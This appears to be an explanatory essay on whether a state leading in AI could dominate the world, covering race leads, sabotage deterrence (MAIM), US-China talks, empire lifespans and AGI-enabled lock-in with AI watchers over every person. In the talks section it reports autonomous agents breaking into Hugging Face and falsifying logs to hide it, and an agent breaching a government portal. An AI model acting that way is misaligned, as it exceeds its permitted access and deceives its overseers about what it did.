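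Davidson takes more seriously the possibility that rivals will copy the leader. In the twentieth century Japan and China grew much faster than the United States because they could adopt technology that others had already invented. AI developers that are behind can catch up in the same way. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it had more computing time to work on a problem, and Davidson says the graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. If the leader sells access to a system, rivals can train their own models on its outputs. They can also hack or spy on the leader, or buy one of its robots and take it apart.

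American firms with advanced AI would want to sell its advice to a German manufacturer, which already has factories and skilled workers. The manufacturer would then build the new robots in Germany, and those robots would help build the next generation there. For this reason, Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if America has a big lead in AI. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. Davidson can imagine it doing so if it wanted to shut out authoritarian rivals, or if a small group had seized power in Washington.

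A successful bloc might then split. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresee this have a reason not to form the bloc. This is less of a problem for a single country, whose government can prevent its provinces from breaking away, or for allies held together by a shared ideology.

Even if the leader did reach 90 per cent of world output, the others would catch up when technology approached its limits, as the smaller economy does in the equation. Davidson suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever captured most of the rest would keep a vast advantage even after everyone had the same technology. But other states would see this coming, and it is unclear why a country with 60 per cent of world output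 could take much more than 60 per cent of the solar system.

Davidson also considers whether one company could do it. A company with a monopoly on the best AI would still need factories. If it acquired $1 trillion of equipment that could copy itself every month, after nine months it would have $512 trillion, more than the world's current stock of productive capital, which is worth about $400 trillion. Davidson at first thought this unlikely because he expected doubling to take about a year. He later found it more plausible if very rapid progress in AI software came first.

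He concludes that a country or bloc could probably outgrow the rest if it tried hard enough to prevent others from copying it, but he doesn't know whether one would succeed. His argument assumes that no one uses force.

### How far ahead the leaders are

Leads among AI models have been short. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, led the Epoch index for about a year, and Epoch AI finds that no later model has held first place for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

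However, a company can stay ahead for longer than any one of its models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.9 in March 2026, and its GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 seven weeks later. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 in June. The difference between the last two scores is well within the margin of error, so at least two American companies were practically level.

The gap between countries is larger. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, among the strongest Chinese models in Epoch AI's data, scored 153.2 in May 2026, about the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro six months earlier (153.4). Epoch finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the eight-point gap between Qwen3.7-Max and GPT-5.5 Pro equals about seven months of progress. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was roughly as far behind. These estimates could be off by several months, because the error range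 for Qwen3.7-Max runs from 150.8 to 160.4.

At the present pace, a seven-month lead is small compared with America's four-year nuclear monopoly. But if AI research became ten times as fast for whoever automated it first, they would make almost six years of progress, at the present pace, in seven months.

Public scores may also understate the lead, because developers use their best systems before they sell them. In an OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026), the daily computing cost of the median researcher's coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise in late July began when staff got access to the model that OpenAI released in September as GPT-6 Astra. If so, staff had it more than a month before customers did. OpenAI released it first to selected organisations. Rivals can't train on the outputs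 of a system they can't use, though they can still hire its developers or steal its code.

Control of chips could make the American lead last longer. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. If experiments are the bottleneck in AI research, a country with fewer chips will gain less from automating that research. But the restrictions give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain, and they do not stop Chinese developers from learning from published American work. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks that America is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

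### What rivals could do first

A state that believes it can catch up will probably keep copying. To become dominant, the leader would have to turn its advantage into power faster than others could copy it, as European conquerors once did. Copying may become harder if AI takes over the research, because fewer people would know the important secrets, so spies would have fewer people to recruit. But a stolen copy of the AI might then be worth more than any number of recruits.

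Weaker states have often combined against the strongest, and in AI they could pool their chips, money and markets. At present, cooperation between states mostly favours America, because the companies that make the most advanced chips and the machines to print them are in Taiwan and the Netherlands, which cooperate with Washington. An American government that tried to become far more powerful than its allies might lose that cooperation.

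War is also possible, and nuclear weapons make it hard to see how economic size alone could bring world domination. A country with 1 per cent of world output and 300 nuclear warheads could still destroy several of the leader's cities, since three warheads would get through even if the leader's defences stopped 99 per cent of them. Outgrowing everyone else would make the world unipolar, but subduing a nuclear-armed state would also require a capability such as a reliable way to find every submarine or disable every launch system. Those who fear a sudden jump think AI might provide that capability, and a rival who shared their fear would have to act before the leader had it.

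*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a policy based on this fear. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. According to AI Safety Newsletter's summary, also titled *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that a state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it and be able to threaten its rivals, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Either outcome leaves its rivals worse off, so they have good reason to sabotage the project.

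Sabotage could start with spying and move on to hidden cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If those failed, a rival could attack a data centre's power supply and finally fire missiles at the building. If every great power knows that the others can do this, none will expect a bid for dominance to succeed, so none will make one. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

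Unlike a nuclear power, which threatens to retaliate after an attack, a state under MAIM has to strike before it suffers any harm, based on a guess about what a research project will produce. Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival became dominant. Sabotage carries an expected loss of 20, mainly because it might start a war, and works half the time. The attack is then worthwhile only if the project has more than a 40 per cent chance of succeeding when left alone, since 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20. Early in a project, the evidence will seldom support an estimate that high. Later, the rival may have copied its systems to many well-defended sites, making sabotage less likely to work. If it works only one time in six, it is not worthwhile even against a project that is certain to succeed.

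Critics doubt that states could tell when to attack. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that rivals would have trouble seeing how close a project was to superintelligence. Satellites can photograph data centres but cannot detect a better algorithm. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) does not discuss deterrence, but it gives another reason for doubt. Its model compares the strength of the feedback in AI research with how quickly further progress gets harder. In the model, feedback can become self-amplifying before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can be rapid even when feedback is weak. A rival that waits for visible acceleration may therefore attack too late, and one that treats any rapid progress as a warning may attack unnecessarily.

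A related problem is deciding which advance in AI should trigger sabotage. Everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion, but AI improves in small steps, and no single step is obviously a bid for dominance. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raise this objection, among others, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). A government could set a specific threshold, such as AI research without human involvement, but it would then need to know what was happening inside its rival's laboratories, and the rival could stop just short of the threshold.

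Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, worry that sabotage could escalate. A missile strike on a data centre is an attack on another country's territory, and that country may well retaliate. The country leading in AI may not believe a threat of sabotage that is too dangerous to carry out. Hidden cyberattacks are less likely to start a war, but they also deter less, because a state can hardly fear attacks it does not know about.

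Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead into a permanent advantage. They argue that capable states would threaten sabotage in any case, and that the right measures could make those threats more stabilising. This is a plausible forecast of what governments would want to do, but it does not show that they would recognise the danger in time. If states would make such threats anyway, it becomes more urgent that they agree in advance on what counts as a danger.

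### Talks and proposals to slow down

A government could also misjudge an attack that an AI agent carried out by itself. If an American agent broke into a Chinese power company, for example, Beijing might take it for sabotage. VOA recounts that in 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

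The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting such incidents and to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because President Donald Trump dislikes the word "artificial", while the Chinese text quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments planned the next round for November.

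The channel will need rules before it can do much. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist whom VOA interviewed, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to share. Even a working channel would cover only accidents. Beijing would not learn from it how close an American project was to superintelligence, which is what a state deciding whether to sabotage the project would most want to know.

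Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This could reduce the risk that software starts a war, but it does not limit how capable either side's AI may become. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

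Some AI companies have asked for a slower race. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to allow outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, but neither company can bring about the other two measures alone.

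Pacing would make a sudden jump less likely and give rivals more time to respond. But the leader loses part of its lead if others do not join in. A country seven months ahead that stops for three months while its rival carries on will be only four months ahead when it starts again. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi had said in July that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and he has encouraged other countries to use open-source AI. A country that is behind has an interest in taking this position, because openly available models make it harder for anyone to keep a lead.

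## How long dominant states have lasted and how they ended

A country that won a decisive lead in AI could later lose it. The history of large empires, and of the few states far stronger than all their rivals, is the best guide to how long such a lead might last.

### How long empires held their land

Taagepera measures an empire's duration from when it first exceeds half of its stable maximum area to when it falls below half again. This avoids having to date an obscure beginning or a lingering end.

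Taagepera found that 78 major polities that had ended lasted a median of 130 years, with no tendency for durations to rise or fall over five thousand years. Only 16 of the 78 lasted 300 years or more. Elam, in what is now south-western Iran, may have lasted 1,100 years, but its history is poorly documented. The Parthian and Sassanid empires, which ruled Iran one after the other and which he counts as one polity, lasted 700 years.

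Larger empires did not last longer. The table gives Taagepera's own figure for the Ottomans, and estimates for the others based on the areas he lists at successive dates:

| Polity | Peak area (Mm²) | Years above half of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Inca | 2.0 | about 50 |
| French | 11.5 | about 70 |
| Mongol | 24 | about 85 |
| Assyrian | 1.4 | about 95 |
| British | 35 | about 110 |
| Islamic Caliphate | 11 | about 185 |
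| Spanish | 13.7 | about 185 |
| Ottoman | 5.2 | 390 |

These durations measure how long a polity kept its territory, regardless of who ruled it. Taagepera counts the Persian Empire as continuing when Alexander took it from Darius III, and Russia as continuing when Lenin's party took it from the tsars' successors. He treats successive regimes with much the same territory as one polity if the gap between them is shorter than 30 per cent of the first one's duration. By this rule, Qing China and the People's Republic are a single polity, despite the revolution of 1911 and almost four decades of division.

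How one decides when an empire ended can change its measured duration by centuries. Taagepera's *Size and Duration of Empires Growth-Decline Curves, 3000 to 600 B.C* (1978) counts the Hyksos, foreign rulers who held Egypt for about eighty years until 1570 BC, as a break between the Middle and New Empires, because part of their power base seems to have stayed in Syria and Palestine. If they had instead become Egyptian rulers, the two would count as one empire of record duration.

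A state can also lose its lead over its rivals without losing any land. If China overtook the United States, for example, American borders would not move. Taagepera's figures are therefore an imperfect guide to how long a state stays ahead, and may well be too high.

Empires that grew slowly tended to last longer. With R as the number of years an empire took to grow from 20 to 80 per cent of its maximum size, the average duration D was roughly

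D = 25√R

An empire that took 25 years to rise would thus last 125 years, and one that took 100 years would last 250. Russia took 235 years to rise, so it would last about 385 years from 1665, or until 2050. Taagepera adds that half of all large polities last longer than the formula predicts.

The correlation is weak, and part of it is built into the definitions. D is counted from the point when a state reaches half of its peak size, so it includes the later part of the rise. If Russia's growth had been symmetrical, nearly 120 of its 385 years would come from this overlap. The formula gives 56 years for a power that rises in five years, but there is little reason to trust it for such a fast rise, because Taagepera considers most measured rise times of twenty years or less questionable.

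Faster messages seem to have made empires larger but not more durable, since empires did not last longer after horse relays spread, from about 600 BC. It is too early to tell whether the telegraph made them last longer. Taagepera and Nemčok's chapter *Empires* lists the durations of 98 empires, and only 12 of them belong to the period since 1800. None of the 12 has had much more than two centuries to last, and those that have already ended are bound to be the shorter-lived ones. The short durations of the British and French empires therefore don't show that the telegraph made empires less durable, though they give no sign that it made them more durable.

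### Whether states become more fragile with age

A median of 130 years doesn't tell us whether an empire that has already lasted that long is safer than a new one or in more danger. Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, concluded that it is neither. He studied 41 empires from between 3000 BC and AD 600, using Taagepera's data, and found that their lifespans fit an exponential curve:

P(lifespan of at least t years) = e^(−t/τ)

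Here τ is the average lifespan, about 220 years. The curve implies that an empire's risk of ending is constant at 1/τ, or about 0.45 per cent a year. An empire therefore has a 37 per cent chance of ending within the next century, whether it is 20 years old or 200.

A larger study, Ciliberti's *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (2025), supports him. It used a database of 168 empires that economists had compiled to study trade. The average lifespan was 298 years, the median was 210, and the standard deviation was 310. An exponential curve with the same average has a median of 207 and a standard deviation of 298. A formal test found no significant departure from the curve, though the test was somewhat lenient because Ciliberti had taken the average from the same data he was testing.

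Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, reached a different result with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the risk of death. The method divides the number of states that ended at each age by the number that had survived to that age. The risk of a state ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. According to Andrew Curry's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), the pattern appeared both in 324 states from MOROS, a new dataset, and in 291 polities from Seshat.

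*Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis* (2023), a press release from the Santa Fe Institute, notes that a person's risk of death doubles every six or seven years, so hardly anyone lives much past 100. The risk to states, however, stops rising, so a few can last far longer than the rest.

The two results therefore conflict only about young states, since both imply that a state's risk of ending doesn't depend on its age after the first two centuries. Arbesman's sample may also have been too small to detect a moderately lower risk among young states. With a constant risk, about 15 of his 41 empires should have ended in their first century, but chance alone could easily have made that 12 or 18. Ciliberti's sample is four times as large, so chance is a less convincing explanation for his result.

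The studies also count different things as an ending. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024), an end date may mark a full collapse or only a change of dynasty. Rome's change from republic to empire can count as an ending, although Rome kept its provinces. Ciliberti treats Rome and Byzantium as one empire that lasted more than a millennium, but counts each Chinese dynasty separately. Regimes might become more fragile with age even if the territories they rule do not.

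Short-lived states may be missing from MOROS, which could also explain some of the rise in risk that Scheffer and colleagues found. To qualify, a state needed institutions that could work without relying on its ruler's charisma. A conqueror's realm that fell apart when he died might fail this test, and leaving out such realms would make young states look safer than they were.

Each empire's risk of ending may change over time even if the average risk across many empires is constant. Suppose a group starts with 100 fragile states and 100 sturdy ones, and each century half of the surviving fragile states and a tenth of the surviving sturdy ones end. In the first century 60 of the 200 end, or 30 per cent. In the second, 34 of the remaining 140 end, or 24 per cent. The average risk falls because more of the fragile states have gone, even though no state has become safer. If real states differ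 in this way and the average risk stays level, the individual states must be getting weaker as they age.

Chinese dynasties are a small sample, and they can support opposite conclusions about whether states become more likely to end as they age. Chi Xu, one of Scheffer's co-authors, says in the Santa Fe press release that Chinese dynasties had an upper limit of about 300 years, which suggests that the risk rises with age. Kemp cites a study in which the lifespans of 22 Chinese dynasties fitted a power law, which implies that the risk falls with age. Harper, in *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences*, finds that risk rises with age for civilisations between 3000 BC and AD 1000, but the end of a civilisation is even harder to date than the end of a state.

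Scheffer and colleagues suggest that states may lose resilience through environmental damage, growing complexity, rising inequality or institutions that exploit their subjects. Lifespans alone cannot show which of these matters. Co-author Tim Kohler says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and other disasters are often just triggers, and that their effect depends on a society's internal condition.

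The larger studies show no sign that a state becomes steadily safer the longer it survives, and it may not visibly weaken before it ends. Ciliberti estimated the size of each empire by counting the modern countries it covered. On average, empires that lasted less than three centuries grew to their maximum size and stayed there until they ended, while longer-lasting ones shrank noticeably in the last fifth of their existence. This measure is crude, since a small part of Europe can contain as many countries as a large part of Asia, but Ciliberti found the same pattern before and after AD 500.

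### Whether rivals bring a dominant power down

These lifespans cover both strong and weak states. Political scientists have a separate theory that when one state is much stronger than all others, its strength will turn the others against it.

Kenneth Waltz argued in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that unipolarity, in which one state is dominant, is the least durable arrangement of the international system. He reasoned that states fear any power that could overwhelm them, even one that currently behaves well, because no world government protects them. They respond by arming themselves or forming alliances, which is called balancing. Waltz thought a dominant power would also weaken itself by taking on too many tasks abroad.

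In *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993), Christopher Layne expected new great powers to end American predominance between 2000 and 2010. France, the strongest state in Europe around 1660, and Britain, the strongest around 1860, each faced strong rivals within about fifty years, which supported his argument. But neither had as large a lead as the United States had in 1993. Japan and Germany, the challengers he thought most likely, never tried to match American military power.

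Wohlforth argued in 1999 that this was to be expected, because a large enough lead makes balancing hopeless. If the leader has 40 units of power and five other states have 10 each, four of them together can only equal the leader, so all five must join to outweigh it. Each would prefer that the others bear the expense and the danger, and any that hesitates can wreck the alliance. Geography also helps the United States. If China arms, its neighbours India and Japan have more to fear from it than from the distant United States, so they may balance against China instead.

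In Monteiro's theory, nuclear-armed states can tolerate a much stronger power unless it tries to hold back their economies, because they would then expect their arsenals and influence to fall behind too.

Relations between the United States and China offer a partial test of Monteiro's theory. The United States imposed broad tariffs on China in 2018 and restricted its access to advanced chips in 2022. The US Defense Department estimated that China's stock of nuclear warheads grew from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024. This fits the theory, but satellite images showed China building hundreds of new missile silos in 2021, so the 2022 chip controls can't have started the build-up. China might also have armed simply because it could now afford to.

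European history shaped much of this debate, but Europe may be unusual. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), by Wohlforth, Richard Little, Stuart Kaufman and colleagues, therefore examined eight cases from other state systems, covering more than two thousand years. The cases included Assyria and its neighbours, Rome's rise in the Mediterranean, and the Chinese kingdoms that Qin conquered.

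Balancing often failed because the threatened states left the fighting to one another, joined the stronger side or recognised the danger too late. Qin defeated its six main rivals one by one between 230 and 221 BC, although together they could have resisted it far better. Wohlforth and colleagues concluded that state systems have no general tendency towards balance. Whether one power came to dominate depended more on how well it could administer what it conquered and on whether new powers entered from outside the system.

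This is strong evidence against the claim that balancing reliably prevents dominance, but much weaker evidence that dominance lasts. Qin's dynasty fell to rebels within fifteen years of unifying China. Assyria reached its greatest size around 670 BC, and the Babylonians and Medes had together destroyed it by 608 BC, so balancing sometimes succeeded, but late. Rome, however, dominated the Mediterranean for centuries, partly by granting citizenship to the people it had conquered.

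Scholars disagree about whether American unipolarity has ended. Jennifer Lind argues in *Back to Bipolarity* (2024) that China is now strong enough, by the standards of past great powers, to count as a second superpower. In *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023), Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth argue against the view that the world has many great powers. They accept that the American lead has shrunk, but call the result "partial unipolarity". In January 2025 Marco Rubio, the new US secretary of state, called the unipolar period an anomaly.

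The size of America's lead over China depends on how one measures power. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put American military spending in 2024 at $997 billion and China's at an estimated $314 billion, but Chinese soldiers and shipyards cost less, so the real gap is smaller. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), Michael Beckley proposed multiplying a country's output by its output per person, because a large, poor population consumes much of what it produces. By this measure, the United States had about ten times China's power in 2024 at market exchange rates, but only about two and a half times after adjusting for China's lower prices.

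Layne's date was too early on most measures. Wohlforth's prediction has held up better so far, but American unipolarity, if it still exists, is only 35 years old. All the empires in the table above held more than half of their peak area for longer than that, so 35 years is too short to show that he was right about its durability.

### What ended them

Empires have ended through conquest, succession disputes, revolt, secession and an inability to pay for government. These causes often occur together, so the examples below are sorted by the main reason the ruler lost control of his territory.

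Spanish invaders conquered the Inca empire, which covered 2 million square kilometers in 1527. When they seized its ruler, Atahualpa, in 1532, he had just won a war for the throne against his half-brother, Huáscar, and European disease had probably killed many of his subjects. A united empire might have been much harder for a few hundred soldiers to conquer.

In the seventh century, King Harsha gained control of about 1 million square kilometers of northern India. He left no successor who could hold this territory together, and it broke up soon after he died in 647 or 648.

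The Mongols' Yuan dynasty lost China to rebellions that began in 1351, after floods, epidemics and a collapse in the value of its paper money. By 1368 one of the rebel leaders had founded the Ming dynasty and driven the Mongol court back to the steppe. Mongol rulers kept some of their northern lands, but the area they held fell by about half.

Spain lost most of its empire to secession. By Taagepera's figures, it held 13.7 million square kilometres in 1810 and 0.9 million in 1830, after most of its American colonies had become independent. Napoleon had occupied Spain and removed its king in 1808, which left the colonists unsure whom they should obey.

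The western Roman Empire is probably the clearest case of fiscal failure. In 439 the Vandals captured Carthage, and the empire lost the rich tax revenue of North Africa. A few years later the emperor Valentinian III admitted in a law that his revenues could no longer feed and clothe his soldiers. His successors depended increasingly on commanders they could not pay, and one of them deposed the last emperor in Italy in 476.

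Conquest is probably a smaller danger to a dominant state than to a weak one, since few rivals can attack it. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* reproduces this pattern in a computer simulation of farming states in Africa and Eurasia. As a simulated state's population grows, more people want elite positions, and the state breaks down when there are too few positions for them. About 30 per cent of the simulated states end this way, and neighbours annex the rest. But all the largest simulated empires break down from within, and they last no longer than smaller states.

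The simulation assumes this kind of breakdown, so it cannot show that real empires fell for the same reason. History does support the more general point. None of the five largest polities in Taagepera's tables (the British, Mongol, Russian, Qing and Spanish empires) lost most of its land to a foreign conqueror. Britain and Spain lost colonies to independence, and branches of Genghis Khan's family divided the Mongol Empire among themselves. Qing rule ended in revolution. Russia still holds about three-quarters of its peak area, and most of what it lost went to Soviet republics that became independent in 1991.

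An empire may also be in most danger when its ruler seems strongest. *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) models a state as a set of factions, each of which can accept its position or bear the losses of rebelling. A little discontent is usually harmless, but if power becomes unequal enough, a small increase can make the state collapse suddenly. In the model, this is most likely when the leaders are at the height of their power and can most easily fight foreign wars or rule by decree. Lawson and Oak had no precise data to test this, so they checked only that the result held when they varied the model's assumptions.

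## Whether AI would remove the causes of collapse

Quarrelling heirs and unpaid soldiers helped to end many past empires. A government that ran on AI systems might need neither heirs nor soldiers, and several writers think it could therefore last far longer than any state in history. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes the most detailed case, claiming that artificial general intelligence would allow people to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The paper focuses on whether this would be feasible and says much less about whether anyone would do it.

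Finnveden and colleagues call this result lock-in. A feature of the world, such as who rules or by which values, becomes locked in at a certain moment if its long-run outcome was quite uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) had defined lock-in as a state in which key aspects of the future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because they would have to say for whom change is impossible. For example, a dictator who could free his subjects but never will has still locked in their subjection. A government can also last without locking in its values, as Rome's did when its emperors adopted Christianity.

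### How much safer a state would have to become

Half of the major polities in Taagepera's data held most of their land for less than 130 years. If a state's risk of ending is the same every year, as Arbesman found for ancient empires, then a median life of M years implies a yearly risk of

r = ln 2 / M ≈ 0.693 / M

A median life of 130 years implies a yearly risk of collapse of about 0.5 per cent, and a median life of a million years implies a risk of about one in 1.4 million. To have a median life of a million years, an AI-based power would therefore need a yearly risk of collapse about 7,700 times lower than that of a historical empire.

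Removing most of the old dangers would not be enough. If conquest, succession disputes, revolt and bankruptcy each accounted for a quarter of the risk, and AI abolished three of them, the median lifespan would rise from 130 years to only 520. If AI cut all four by 99 per cent, the median would be 13,000 years. There may also be dangers that history doesn't show, because something else always ended the state first. A disaster that strikes a state once in 50,000 years would probably have left no example among Taagepera's polities, but it would rule out a median of a million years.

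A ruler could build up this security in stages. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a world government that secures itself for ten years, uses those years to secure the next 20, and then the next 40, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Seventeen such periods would add up to 1.3 million years. But a government with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each period would have only a 17 per cent chance of surviving all of them. To do better after a first decade with those odds, it would need a higher chance of surviving some later periods, even though they are longer and the last is 655,000 years.

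### Storing a goal, acting on it and defending it

An institution can pursue one goal for a million years only if it remembers what the goal was. Written constitutions and holy books record too little for this, since nobody can ask the people who wrote them about dilemmas they never considered. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole minds instead, such as an emulation (a detailed simulation of a particular person's brain) or an AI system that had discussed many difficult cases with the founders. The institution would start a fresh copy for each new dilemma and ask it what to do. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

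The institution also has to act on the goal. At present it would have to rely on people, who also have goals of their own. AI systems might be made to pursue only the institution's goal, but this requires solving the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Nobody has done so yet. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant institution would face a relatively easy version of the problem. It would need only human-level systems, not superintelligent ones. It could ban competing AI, so its own could be slow and expensive, and it could spend years studying how a single system thinks. The founder might even accept an imperfect copy of his values if the alternative was a long line of heirs who might share them even less.

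Finally, the institution has to prevent anyone from stopping it. The argument assumes that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then run loyal AI systems that far outnumber people, and in the extreme case assign one to watch each person.

In 2022, hardware roughly as powerful as a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, giving each person one watcher, day and night, would have cost about $88,000 per person a year, or some $700 trillion for eight billion people, several times world output. But the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and a hundredfold fall would reduce the total to $7 trillion. Finnveden and colleagues also doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary, since the institution might only need to stop people from building very destructive weapons or settling in space without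 permission.

Natural disasters matter more over such long periods than over the lifespan of an ordinary government. The paper cites Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying humanity or permanently ending civilisation this century. If that risk stayed constant, the median survival time would be at most about 690,000 years, even with no other dangers. AI systems would be hardier than people, though. Asteroids and volcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust, which kills crops, and machines could run on nuclear power until the sky cleared.

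The paper presents the storage and defence parts of its argument as solid and the part on faithful execution as less certain. It identifies no credible objection to total stability, but cannot rule out every way in which an AI system's goals might change. It expresses particular confidence that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating completely. The paper also assumes that using AGI would cost no more than employing people.

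### The old dangers one by one

Finnveden and colleagues list four sources of past instability, and AI is supposed to deal with each in a different way.

The paper has the least to offer on foreign intervention as a cause of collapse. Hitler intended his Reich to last a thousand years, but foreign powers defeated it after twelve. Japan had almost completely suppressed firearms until an American fleet arrived in 1853 and gave its rulers a reason to rearm. AI alone does not remove this danger, so the paper assumes a world government, or something similarly broad, and claims only that people could establish one if a large enough part of the world wanted to. The argument therefore offers much less reassurance to a power that dominated half the world.

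AI systems would not age or die, and people can copy them and store them in many places. How much this would prolong a regime is unclear. The paper mentions an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, not yet published at the time, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, evidently because most dictators lose power for other reasons first. MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have copied his own mind and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. But as Finnveden and colleagues point out, people's goals are partly about themselves, so each copy would care about its own happiness, and the copies might not have stayed united for long.

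New technologies have sometimes favoured new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism spread. The paper predicts that this kind of disruption will stop once people have invented all the major technologies. It might stop much earlier, because a coalition with an overwhelming lead could survive even if an invention gave its opponents some advantage.

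Rebellions have succeeded when the regime's supporters turned on it or stood aside, or when the rebels defeated those who stayed loyal. AI soldiers and officials would rule out the first possibility if they were truly loyal, and a large enough advantage in force would rule out the second. MacAskill adds that rulers might one day choose the preferences of new generations, whether AI or human. Their subjects would then approve of the regime, so it would hardly need to watch them.

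The paper says its list is incomplete, and the list leaves out the western Roman Empire's main problem, a shortage of money. AI soldiers would not need wages, but they would need electricity, chips and repairs. Finnveden and colleagues expect a society with such AI to be extremely rich, so running out of money may be less of a threat than it was to Rome.

### Succession and the outside world

The economist Bryan Caplan had asked a similar question in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He asked whether the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century, which used terror to try to remake human behaviour, were bound to be short-lived or just happened to be.

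Caplan thinks totalitarian regimes could have lasted much longer. Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their regimes were very secure even while millions of their subjects starved. The systems softened under their successors, when conditions were already better. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping in effect returned farming to private hands, and Gorbachev began moderate reforms that got out of control. Caplan argues that totalitarianism ended because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it.

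Caplan attributes much of this change of heart to the outside world. Senior officials could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime could cut itself off to prevent this, but it would then miss out on foreign ideas and fall behind, until its neighbours could remove it at little risk. He concludes that totalitarian rule would be much more stable if it covered the whole world. Officials would have no better society to see, and stagnation would no longer endanger the regime. A few totalitarian states that divided the world among them, as in Orwell's *1984*, could be nearly as stable.

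North Korea is a partial exception to this dilemma. It has existed beside a far richer South since 1948, and power has passed from father to son twice. Nuclear weapons and Chinese support have helped it survive, but the case suggests that a closed regime can last for generations without ruling the world. The rest of Caplan's evidence is thin too, as he acknowledges. The Soviet bloc's regimes fell together, so he counts them as little more than one observation.

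Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand. He would raise this to 25 per cent if the number of countries fell to one, and lower it to 0.1 per cent if the number did not fall. These figures imply that a single country is at most 20 per cent likely, because a quarter of 20 per cent is already 5 per cent. Yet he also writes that world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. By this he may have meant a government whose members would still count as countries.

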